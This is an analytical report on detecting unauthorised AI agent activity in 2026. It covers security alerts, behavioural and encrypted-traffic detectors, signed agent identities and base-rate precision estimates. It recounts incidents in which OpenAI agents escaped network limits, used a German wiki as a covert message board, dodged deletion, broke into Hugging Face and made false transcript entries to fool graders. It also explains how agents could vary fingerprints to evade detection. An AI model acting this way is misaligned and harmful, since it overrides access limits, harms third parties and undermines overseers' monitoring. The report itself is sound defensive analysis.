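Intruders and coding agents both run commands, download programs and look for stored passwords. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) examines a week of records from June 2026 of AI agents' actions that the security company's rules blocked on its customers' Windows computers. Counted by computers affected, 56% of the blocks came from rules against stealing credentials and 29% from rules against running suspicious code. These are shares of the blocks on agents, so they do not measure how often an agent sets off a rule. Sophos calls the shift "not large yet" and describes the analysis as a first pass.

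One cause of the credential alarms was an add-on that lets a coding agent operate a web browser, which involves decrypting the browser's stored login data. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly benign but that the rule was right to fire. In another case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool that intruders often misuse. When Sophos blocked it, Codex tried several variations and then switched to a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. One rule, written more than five years ago to catch disguised commands, began firing on agents because they format some commands in a similar way.

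Fishbein supplies the counts that Sophos leaves out. Intezer, which sells automated triage, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI tools, and their monthly number rose almost eightfold between February and June 2026. Intezer investigated these alerts and sorted them by what had happened, regardless of the severity the original detector had assigned. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

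| Class | Definition | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A genuine exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission prompts switched off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise, or an attacker's operation that exploits the adoption of AI | 0.02% | 15 |

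The noise included the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude, which set off a ransomware alarm at several customers. The confirmed attacks were phishing e-mails that used the names of AI companies, and none came from an organisation's own agent. The boundaries between the classes are not sharp, though. The article's examples of attacks include a coding program that copied memory likely to contain passwords, apparently while trying to fix a bug.

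The sorting found no hostile agents among the 73,000 AI-related alerts. If the alerts were independent and the sorting was correct, the rule of three would put the share of alerts from hostile agents below about 1 in 24,000. The alerts were certainly not independent, since one rule at one customer produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts in response to a coding agent setting up its working environment. The sorting is harder to judge, because an attack through a coding agent that looked like a developer's work would have been classified as noise. An attack that set off no rule would not be in the data.

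Intezer's triage software also classified the same alerts without human help. It labelled 79.8% benign, closed 81.7% automatically and escalated 5.4% to an analyst. Since 94.1% turned out to be noise, at least 14% of the alerts were harmless but labelled suspicious or malicious. Even if all 15 or so real attacks were among the 3,900 escalated alerts, analysts would have read about 270 escalations for each attack.

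Both companies recommend adjusting old rules to allow for known agents. Each exception also gives an attacker somewhere to hide, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect hostile agents to blend in with the legitimate agent tools on a network. Fishbein also suggests isolating agents in a container or virtual machine, which limits the damage they can do and separates their actions from the user's. But security software on the computer itself cannot observe agents inside containers or virtual machines, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers.

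### Telling agents from people and scripts

Websites have little access to what happens on a visitor's computer, so researchers have tried to detect agents from how visitors move the mouse, type and scroll. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, first tried detectors that classify visitors only as human or bot. Three of the four misclassified between 30% and 39% of agents as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors caught every agent in all 30 runs.

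The agents stood out because the software that operates their browser does not produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. This held even when the researchers replayed recorded human cursor movements through the software. The missing movements are evidence of automation, but not specifically of a language model, because a simple script using the same software could leave the same trace.

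Wang and colleagues compared seven agents with 56 students on a website built for the study. The agents jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some pasted text instead of typing it, and one used the Windows paste shortcut while reporting that it ran on a Mac. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined such behaviour with technical details of the connection.

| Study | Who was in the test | Main result | Result under harder conditions |
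|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | 1,025 sessions each of one agent, simulated bots and people solving CAPTCHA puzzles | Every agent caught | Not tested on agents that use other browser software |
| Wang and colleagues | 7,000 sessions by seven agents, 546 by people | F1 score above 0.99 from behaviour alone | 0.63 to 0.80 on a type of task absent from training |
| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, three crawlers and people, all on one website | 100% accuracy | F1 score just above 0.60 after three requests |

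The share of agents in these tests is very different from that on a normal website. Choudhary and colleagues found that one feature caught every agent only by labelling every visitor an agent, so its precision was 33%, the share of agents among the test sessions. With two better features, the detector caught every agent at a precision of 99.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the other visitors. If one visitor in 1,000 were an agent, the same error rate would give a precision of about 25%. The groups also came from different sources and did different tasks, which may account for some of the separation between them.

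In the test by Wang and colleagues, 93% of sessions were agents. Their best detector, which combined behaviour with browser details, made no errors, but only about 109 of the test sessions were human. By the rule of three, it could still wrongly flag up to 2.7% of human sessions. On a site where agents make 1% of visits, its precision could be as low as 27%. The 2.7% limit is itself optimistic because sessions by the same student resemble one another.

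Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, developed a way to judge visits with very few mouse events. Its researchers treated the events like words in a sentence and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on short sequences of them. They found that agents often left gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events while the agent's model chose its next action. At Palisade's honeypot, however, agents could be identified because they responded faster than a person could, so timing has to be interpreted in context.

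The people Akamai's model mistook for agents tended to be those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. That is a normal way to use a website, and the number of false alarms depends on how many people do it. In a hypothetical example, a site has 100,000 visits, 1,000 of them by agents, and a fifth of the human visits are this short. If the model flags 5% of those short visits, it raises 990 false alarms, so its precision would be about 50% even if it caught every agent and made no other mistakes. Akamai's researchers expect richer training and more timing information to reduce these errors.

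A session may not have a single correct label. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a detector that evaluates visits as they proceed. On one day it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 domains. Cloudflare found that behaviour often shifted from human to agent and back within a session. For example, someone might look for flights, let an agent fill in the form and then take over to pay.

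### Fingerprints in encrypted traffic

An observer in the middle of a network can measure the size, direction and timing of packets, but cannot see mouse movements or read encrypted messages. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, divided each conversation with an agent into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes going each way in every slice. An agent that draws a picture, for example, sends some text, pauses and then sends a large burst. A neural network used such patterns to identify which of 50 agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866. When the test also included agents it had not been trained to identify, the median F1 score for the 50 stayed above 0.80.

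*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that ten language models could also be told apart using 176 statistics of their encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a balanced accuracy of 97.7% for identifying models in this way. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for the different models, so it doesn't depend on how rare each model is.

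In these experiments, Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer already knows when a conversation with an AI service starts, that the person uses one agent at a time, and that other browsing does not interfere. The classifier therefore only has to tell agents apart. It does not have to find an agent's traffic among millions of video calls and backups, which is the hardest step for an early-warning system. The observer also sits between the user and the AI company, so it cannot see any connections the agent may make to other systems from the company's own servers.

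### False identities in both directions

Zohaib Ahmed, the head of the detection company Resemble AI, divides agents into declared, undeclared and disguised (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*). Declared agents identify themselves, undeclared agents don't but leave the usual traces of browser automation, and disguised agents alter those traces to look like ordinary visitors. Ahmed considers disguised agents nearly impossible to catch with conventional fingerprinting tools.

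Attackers can also falsely declare their traffic to be an agent's. Over one week in October 2026, according to Pogorelec, the online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, so every visit went to the sign-in page, and every one returned an error. That was about one and a half times the number of visits Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week. A site that admitted visitors based on their declared names would have let this traffic in, and a researcher who counted visits by declared name would have greatly overestimated the use of agents.

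The opposite disguise, automated traffic presenting itself as a desktop browser, appeared at a large telecom company in September. The traffic began the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent and grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. It signed in, completed the extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. It stood out when the browser was updated. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator had updated all its machines. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the telecom company let them continue under monitoring.

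The clue was that thousands of visits changed together, so a detector that judged each visit separately could not have used it. It also worked only because the operator updated everything at once. Updating at the customers' slower pace would have removed it.

At a consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, about 82% of which had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence (2026) attributes them to AI agents that send requests directly, without a browser. It blocked 3.09 million of them based on a single signal, which was that the visitors had not started a normal browsing session before trying to log in and handled cookies differently from people. Ordinary scripts can do the same, so this is better evidence of automation than of a language model. All the agents that Wang and colleagues tested also ran browsers, contrary to Cequence's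 statement that AI agents do not.

Authorisation may leave no trace in the traffic. Ahmed points out that agents set up by employees use the employees' accounts, so in most logs the agents' activity looks like that of a very busy person. He recommends starting with records of which outside applications each employee has allowed to read their mail or files.

### What a signature proves

Web Bot Auth is a proposed Internet standard that lets agents prove a declared identity. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. A visit then works as follows:

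1. The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the website and the address of the public key, and carries an expiry time.
2. The website reads that address from the request and fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has already stored.
3. The website uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the signed parts or used a different private key.
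4. The website decides what the agent may do.

Anyone who copies a signed request may be able to reuse it until it expires, so the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. A valid signature therefore proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request, perhaps for an earlier visit. As the draft points out, it does not prove who operates the agent, that the agent is harmless or that the request is authorised. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another.

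In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced Cloudflare's list of signed agents, with ChatGPT agent among the first four entries. Cloudflare validates these agents' requests and requires their operators to follow its policy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose going further for critical infrastructure such as power and water. Agents there would carry lasting identifiers, which governments would require or reward, so that different organisations could recognise the same agent in their records.

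Signatures would have made the marketplace attack easy to spot, because an impostor can copy an agent's name but cannot produce its signature. This works only if the real agent signs every request, since otherwise an unsigned visit under its name could still be genuine.

Signatures can also help operators find harmful agents by letting them exclude known harmless agents from the search. Suppose a group of websites receives 100,000 agent visits a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector catches 70% of the harmful visits and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises seven real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 0.7%. If 90% of the harmless visits carry valid signatures and the operator excludes them, about 100 false alarms remain and precision rises to 6.5%. Precision improves because the base rate is ten times higher in the remaining traffic, while the detector's error rates stay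 the same.

The example assumes that no harmful agent has a valid signature. In Cloudflare's scheme, the platform that runs the browser signs the requests, whatever task the user or the agent has chosen. An agent that exceeded its instructions on such a platform could therefore have a valid signature, and an operator who set aside all signed traffic would miss it. Investigators could at least use the signature to identify which platform to ask.

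Signing is voluntary, and operators who want to hide their activity have no reason to do it. Many harmless agents do not sign either. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents and give four as examples: Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern. Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks.

Most of the gain is also lost if websites cannot tell unsigned agents from people. Suppose the websites in the example also receive a million human visits a day. Before any agents sign, the websites have to find ten harmful visits among 1.1 million. Setting aside the signed agents leaves about 1.01 million visits, so the base rate rises only from 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 101,000.

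## How unreported AI agent activity was found in 2026

A signature identifies an agent only if its operator wants websites to recognise it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing got round restrictions on their network access and used other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed the two main cases, at a German wiki and at the AI platform Hugging Face, only after outsiders had made them public. The cases are a rough test of detection outside the laboratory because, for most of the signals, investigators have established who noticed them, when, and how those people interpreted them.

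### The German wiki

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming site that anyone can edit. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports only 20 ordinary edits in a decade. The agents that found the site had timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web. OpenAI had apparently meant to let them read pages but not write to them. One agent made the first successful edit on 24 May, and the agents began posting lists of links useful for their tasks.

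*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. Spam is the most likely reason for lists of links to appear on a neglected wiki, and deleting them was sensible whoever had posted them. The moderator had spotted the anomaly within nine days, but a list of links gave little reason to suspect AI agents.

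From 16 June the agents wrote messages to one another and shared answers, making about 13,000 edits in a week. One noticed that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page with a name near the end of the alphabet. The edits stopped on 22 June but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues published their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the first edit.

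The wiki normally gets about 20 edits a decade, or 0.04 a week, so the agents' busiest week was about 340,000 times the baseline. Almost any detector with a baseline for this one site would have raised an alarm. In global traffic, though, the edits were invisible because they averaged under 1,900 a day, or about one for every 110,000 evaluations that Cloudflare's agent detector made on a single day. An observer could watch every dormant site separately, but would also get an alarm whenever an ordinary spammer discovered one of them.

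OpenAI may have noticed the activity long before the researchers did. The wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, and Von Arx and colleagues found that addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped. Thirty-three such addresses visited on 26 June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably discovered the message board and shut the agents down. The timing supports this, but the agents' run could have ended for another reason.

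OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, a day after Reuters reported it. According to Reuters reporter Raphael Satter, the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. The outside researchers who first published the case may therefore not have been the first to detect the agents.

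### Alarms inside OpenAI

Meanwhile, other OpenAI agents were misbehaving on the company's internal network. Many were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes four occasions when its staff noticed something or its detectors flagged it.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden Internet access | None described |
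| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep in the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation and let the run continue |
| 5 July | A server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | Staff rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Staff stopped the evaluations |

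The detector correctly flagged the port sweep, a form of port scan, on 27 June, and the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The run's agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

They seem to have treated the alarm as a benign trigger. Agents in a hacking test are expected to hack, so signs of hacking do little to show whether the test is out of control. But the test did not authorise attacks on the server, and agents had gained administrator access to it the day before the alarm. Two weeks later, agents took the first internal data from Hugging Face.

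The responders needed to know what the agents had permission to attack, and to treat anything else as an incident. A more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the message board's importance at the time, even after the server failed. Agents reached the Internet again on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed.

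OpenAI has since lowered the threshold for acting and now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also reports that its current monitoring of the reasoning that models write while working would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already studied that incident in detail, and it does not report how many false alerts the same monitor would send in an ordinary week.

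### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' side of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, the first internal data left Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, 11 July.

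Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its detectors look for anomalies in its security telemetry, and a language model then separates the signals worth attention from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the system flagged the break-in by correlating several of these signals. Automated triage therefore helped catch an attack, but the disclosure does not include the number of false alarms the system raised.

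The correlation may have come late. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* draws a less flattering account from it. Several layers of Hugging Face's defences had produced signals, but nobody raised their severity, so they were not connected while the attack was under way. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly describes the agents' early exploration as a series of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. This account is compatible with the more flattering one if the signals were connected only towards the end.

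The timing probably didn't help, since 44% of the roughly 17,600 actions recorded between 9 and 13 July took place on the Saturday. The last action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut the agents' network access and about 58 hours after the first internal data got out. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

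When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had worked out that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It thought they might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on a freely available one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

The two companies found the connection by matching their records. After the alarm of 19 July, OpenAI's investigators examined files that the agents had stored with another company and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face replied on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these because of the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. A single match could have been innocent, since some credentials had been exposed on the Internet, but several matches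 this specific were unlikely to be a coincidence.

OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of internal data, and four days from Hugging Face's public announcement, to recognise that its agents might be involved. This timeline comes from OpenAI's report. METR's investigators could not check it because the terms of their review excluded OpenAI's investigation process.

### Searching from a known case

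The attack on Hugging Face led directly to the discovery of the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues looked for other agents on the Internet, starting from a hypothesis about where they might communicate. According to Willison, they asked a language model, Kimi K3, to list kinds of software through which agents with restricted access might still be able to leave messages. Its list included old wikis, and the researchers then searched for examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that they asked OpenAI's Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, where it would look for message boards.

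The wiki then provided much better search terms. Its agents had given themselves odd names, reused phrases and worked on a recognisable set of questions about public statistics. Within hours of publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same names and phrases elsewhere. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that searches public records for agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September the group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Von Arx and colleagues had added ten sites to their own report.

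Most of the finds were small. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents had made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. On some text-sharing sites, searchers found more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Public visitor statistics at Vanderbilt University showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news page, and the requests contained text from a task about crime data.

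A general search for AI agents on such sites would have had a very low base rate and many false positives. A distinctive phrase from the German wiki, however, hardly ever appears by chance in a school's chemistry notes, so a match has a very high likelihood ratio. But searching for such phrases finds only agents that resemble those already known, and would miss agents from another company or later agents with other habits.

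Publication also made the search terms less reliable, since anyone can now copy the names and phrases. If a website's own records show that a post was made in June, it cannot be an imitation of a report published in September. Activity after 4 September could come from imitators or from other researchers testing how the agents had worked.

### The urlquery.net records

The largest set of findings comes from urlquery.net, a security service that visits web addresses and reports what it finds, with many of the reports made public. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, identified about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents trying to get round limits on their access.

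Cable and colleagues divide their evidence into higher and moderate confidence. They link records to one another, and to known agents, by methods, targets and timing. The earliest case they regard as good evidence is from 6 March, when someone or something tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The requester began with a direct request and tried more elaborate methods as each one failed, as an agent with a task to complete might. The most elaborate method appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, many aimed at data sources that the wiki agents had used.

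The number of these requests also collapsed on the same day as the number of edits on the German wiki. If unrelated activity had been equally likely to collapse on any day between mid-April and mid-September, the chance of a match would have been about 1 in 150. The match is fairly strong evidence that the same operator was behind both, but weaker if the searchers compared many dates and would have reported any match.

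The evidence from November 2025 is weaker. It consists of bursts of attempts to retrieve theme park statistics and Thai government data through different addresses. The methods were simpler, and Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were responsible. The attempts are consistent with an agent working on a task, and some of the same data sources appear in the later activity, but a person running a script could have left similar records.

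The study also found that apparent agents had tried to break into three providers of public data while working on ordinary questions. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but they could not rule it out because private scans leave no public report.

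The reports were publicly available, but none of this came to public attention at the time. The study was published on 23 September, more than six months after the Thai request in March. A single failed request for statistics is not much of an anomaly on a service that people use to examine suspicious addresses, and it became informative only when the researchers could compare it with later cases.

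### How many of the finds were real

OpenAI has confirmed its involvement in only some of the cases.

| Find | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| German wiki | Names, messages and visitors' addresses | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Attempt on the Australian health institute | Targets, methods and timing shared with the wiki agents | OpenAI acknowledged involvement in Australian government intrusions that probably include it |
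| Attempt on Data USA | Targets, methods and timing shared with the wiki agents | Linked by the researchers to the confirmed wiki agents |
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico | Similar methods during a data-retrieval task | No direct link to the confirmed agents |
| Most of the Swarmchasers' sites | Names and phrases | Operator unknown, and many finds not independently confirmed |
| Scans from November 2025 | Similar tasks and data sources | Weaker evidence, operator unknown |

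An unconfirmed find may still be correct, because the company may not have checked it or may have chosen not to comment. Axios reported on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki among the sites that the volunteers and researchers were discussing. The share of finds that have been confirmed is therefore a minimum for the precision of these searches, and the true precision could be much higher.

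The precision of the 30,000 scans depends on how often ordinary use of urlquery.net matches the same criteria. If people had submitted ten million other addresses in the same period and the criteria wrongly matched one in 1,000, then 10,000 of the 30,000 scans would be false positives. The criteria may well be far more accurate than that, but confirming a few cases in the collection cannot establish it, because the best-supported cases are also the easiest to confirm.

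Detecting agent activity does not always identify the company behind it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists several later finds. Two of them, a series of searches in historical newspapers and an attempt to answer a test question about a jazz recording, are marked "Model and operator unknown". In a third case, models from MiniMax, Z.ai and xAI tried to get past registration and bot checks during benchmark runs, though Transluce could not establish that any had succeeded. Such attempts are therefore not unique to OpenAI's models, and similar behaviour alone is poor evidence of who was running an agent.

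People looking for unreported agent activity have also found false leads. In early 2026, a social network for AI agents claimed to have 1.5 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated them all, and that anyone could inflate the number with a simple program. Even a real attack can leave misleading evidence. According to SANS, the records Hugging Face's responders had to review were full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. An analyst who took all of this at face value would have reported a much worse break-in than the one that occurred.

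### Readable messages and chosen names

In the wiki case, the content of the messages was the main evidence that the accounts belonged to AI agents. Nolan reported that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The agents used 3,700 different names in about six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, and wrote openly about their tasks, time limits and restrictions. A flow record of the same edits would have shown short connections to an old website. The number of edits could reveal that something was wrong, but distinguishing the agents from spammers required reading the text.

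DSEWiki kept the history of all but the shortest edits, which let Von Arx and colleagues recover most of the pages that moderators had deleted. They would have found little if the site had kept no history or had kept it private. Only OpenAI has the reasoning that the agents wrote while working, which would have been better evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

These agents made only limited efforts to hide from people. Some on the wiki impersonated moderators and moved their messages when pages disappeared, but they left the messages in plain language on a public site. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried harder to conceal what they did, mainly to fool the program that would score their tests. METR found false entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders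 and monitors read.

The same attack gives a rough idea of how much a search can miss when agents encode what they send. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The investigators recovered about four times as many after reproducing the encoding key, but by then they already knew that a break-in had happened and which records to decode.

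## What precision an early-warning system could reach

An early-warning system would have to find campaigns in which AI agents are doing something dangerous without permission, before anyone has reported them. A campaign is a set of related actions by one actor or group of agents across several targets. The investigators at Hugging Face, by contrast, already knew that something had happened. The system's precision depends on how often such campaigns happen and how many of them it catches, and nobody knows either figure.

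### Why the rates are unknown

Cable and colleagues list three previously reported incidents from May to July 2026, at the German wiki, Hugging Face and RubyGems, a public store of software packages. If these were the only such campaigns in a year, the 95% interval for the true rate would be 0.6 to 8.8 a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because the list is probably incomplete and at least two of the three came from the same company.

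Counts of smaller incidents are much higher, but they leave out any campaign that nobody has reported. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers do not share, in 183,420 conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold in about half a year while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest alone probably does not explain the increase. None of these incidents was catastrophic, and somebody noticed each one and chose to post it.

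The operator would also need to know how many campaigns the system had missed to calculate its detection rate. BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the United States set up in 2003 to detect germ attacks on cities, has the same difficulty. The US Government Accountability Office's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) points out that nobody can release live germs in a city to test the samplers, so the tests relied on sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. Engineers can stage an agent attack on a network more easily, but only one they have thought of. The agents on the German wiki wrote in plain language under names that referred to OpenAI, and agents in the next campaign may do neither.

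### Three thousand false alarms a month

An invented example can still show which figures matter. Suppose a system scores 100,000 networks once a day, and one campaign a month affects ten of them, all on the same day. The detector catches half of the affected networks (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly flags one in 1,000 unaffected networks each day (*f* = 0.001). Suppose also that these rates are the same for every network and that errors on different networks are independent.

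A 30-day month has 3 million network-days, of which ten belong to the campaign, so the base rate is 1 in 300,000. The detector raises

0.5 × 10 = 5 real alarms and 0.001 × 3,000,000 = 3,000 false ones,

a precision of 5 in 3,005, or 0.17%. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1.7 in a million, or five false alarms a month across all 100,000 networks. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 1.8 million clean, independent network-days without a single false alarm to show that a detector was that good.

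Public health officials faced the same problem after 2001, when many cities began monitoring hospital visits and medicine sales for signs of a biological attack. Issues in Science and Technology's *Syndromic Surveillance* calculates that if each of the roughly 3,000 US counties ran one such system with a daily false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about three false alarms a day nationwide.

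### Requiring three matching alarms

The system could instead wait until three networks report the same fingerprint on one day. Assume that the campaign leaves one fingerprint everywhere it goes. The chance that at least three of its ten networks raise an alarm is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 94.5%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one or two of the ten could do so.

The detector also raises about 100 false alarms a day, which form 161,700 possible groups of three. If false alarms are spread evenly over *M* fingerprints, the three alarms in a group all match with probability 1/*M*². With 1,000 fingerprints, about 0.16 groups match by chance each day, or 4.9 a month, and precision is

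0.945 / (0.945 + 4.9) ≈ 16%.

With 10,000 fingerprints, chance matches fall to 0.05 a month and precision rises to 95%. The requirement removes almost all false alarms and barely reduces the number of campaigns caught.

That result depends on the false alarms being independent. A faulty update, like the one that set off false reports at York University, can produce the same fingerprint on many networks at once. One such harmless cause a week would add 4.3 false matches a month and reduce precision from 95% to 18%. The table repeats the calculation with ten times as many campaigns and with a tenth as many.

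| Rule for raising a warning | Ten campaigns a month | One a month | One every ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single alarm | 1.6% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Three matches, 1,000 fingerprints | 66% | 16% | 1.9% |
| Three matches, 10,000 fingerprints | 99.5% | 95% | 66% |
| The same, with one shared harmless cause a week | 69% | 18% | 2.1% |

In the last row, chance matches hardly affect precision, which depends on whether campaigns or shared harmless causes are more common. Half the warnings would be real if the harmless causes were slightly rarer than the campaigns. If the three incidents that Cable and colleagues list were a complete count and resembled the campaign in the example, the rate would fall between the last two columns. The agents at the German wiki did not resemble that campaign much, since they did most of their editing on one site.

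Other assumptions in the example are just as favourable. If one common fingerprint accounted for 5% of all false alarms, it would appear on three or more networks on most days. That would add about 26 false matches a month and cut precision from 95% to 3.5%. An operator would soon exclude that fingerprint, but attackers could then imitate it without triggering a warning.

The campaign may also vary its behaviour, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to do. If it leaves two fingerprints, each on five networks, the chance of a three-way match falls from 94.5% to 75%. If it leaves five, each on two networks, a three-way match is impossible. An agent that visited one network a day for ten days would also escape detection. The operator could look for matches over ten days instead of one, but 1,000 false alarms could then match one another, and precision would be about 16% even if the false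 alarms had no shared causes.

### Evidence from networks that stay silent

Seismologists have used a rule of this kind for years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that record ground motion. A computer combines detections from several stations into a suspected event, and analysts review each suspected event. According to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), the treaty's data centre accepts an event as valid only if three or more stations detected it.

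In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) compared ten years of events reported by the computer with the analysts' decisions. Analysts confirmed 41.6% of the 587,407 events. Many of the others were unrelated tremors that the computer had combined into single events. Confirmation meant only that something real had shaken the ground, and nearly all the confirmed events were earthquakes, so the precision for nuclear tests was close to zero.

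The computer had ignored the stations that detected nothing. If a nearby station detected nothing during a supposedly strong tremor, an analyst has good reason to doubt the event. Cohen and colleagues built this reasoning into a program. At a setting that kept 95% of the valid events, a simple version without this reasoning rejected 30% of the false ones. Adding the reasoning raised that to 59%, and the most complex version rejected 72%.

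Silent networks could similarly help distinguish a campaign from a faulty update. A faulty update should affect nearly every machine that received it, while a campaign may affect ten networks and leave thousands of similar ones alone. If such a check worked as well on networks as the best seismic program did, it would raise the precision in the example from 18% to 42%. But seismologists have a physical theory of which stations should detect a tremor, and nobody has a comparable theory of where a group of agents should leave traces.

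### What happened in New York

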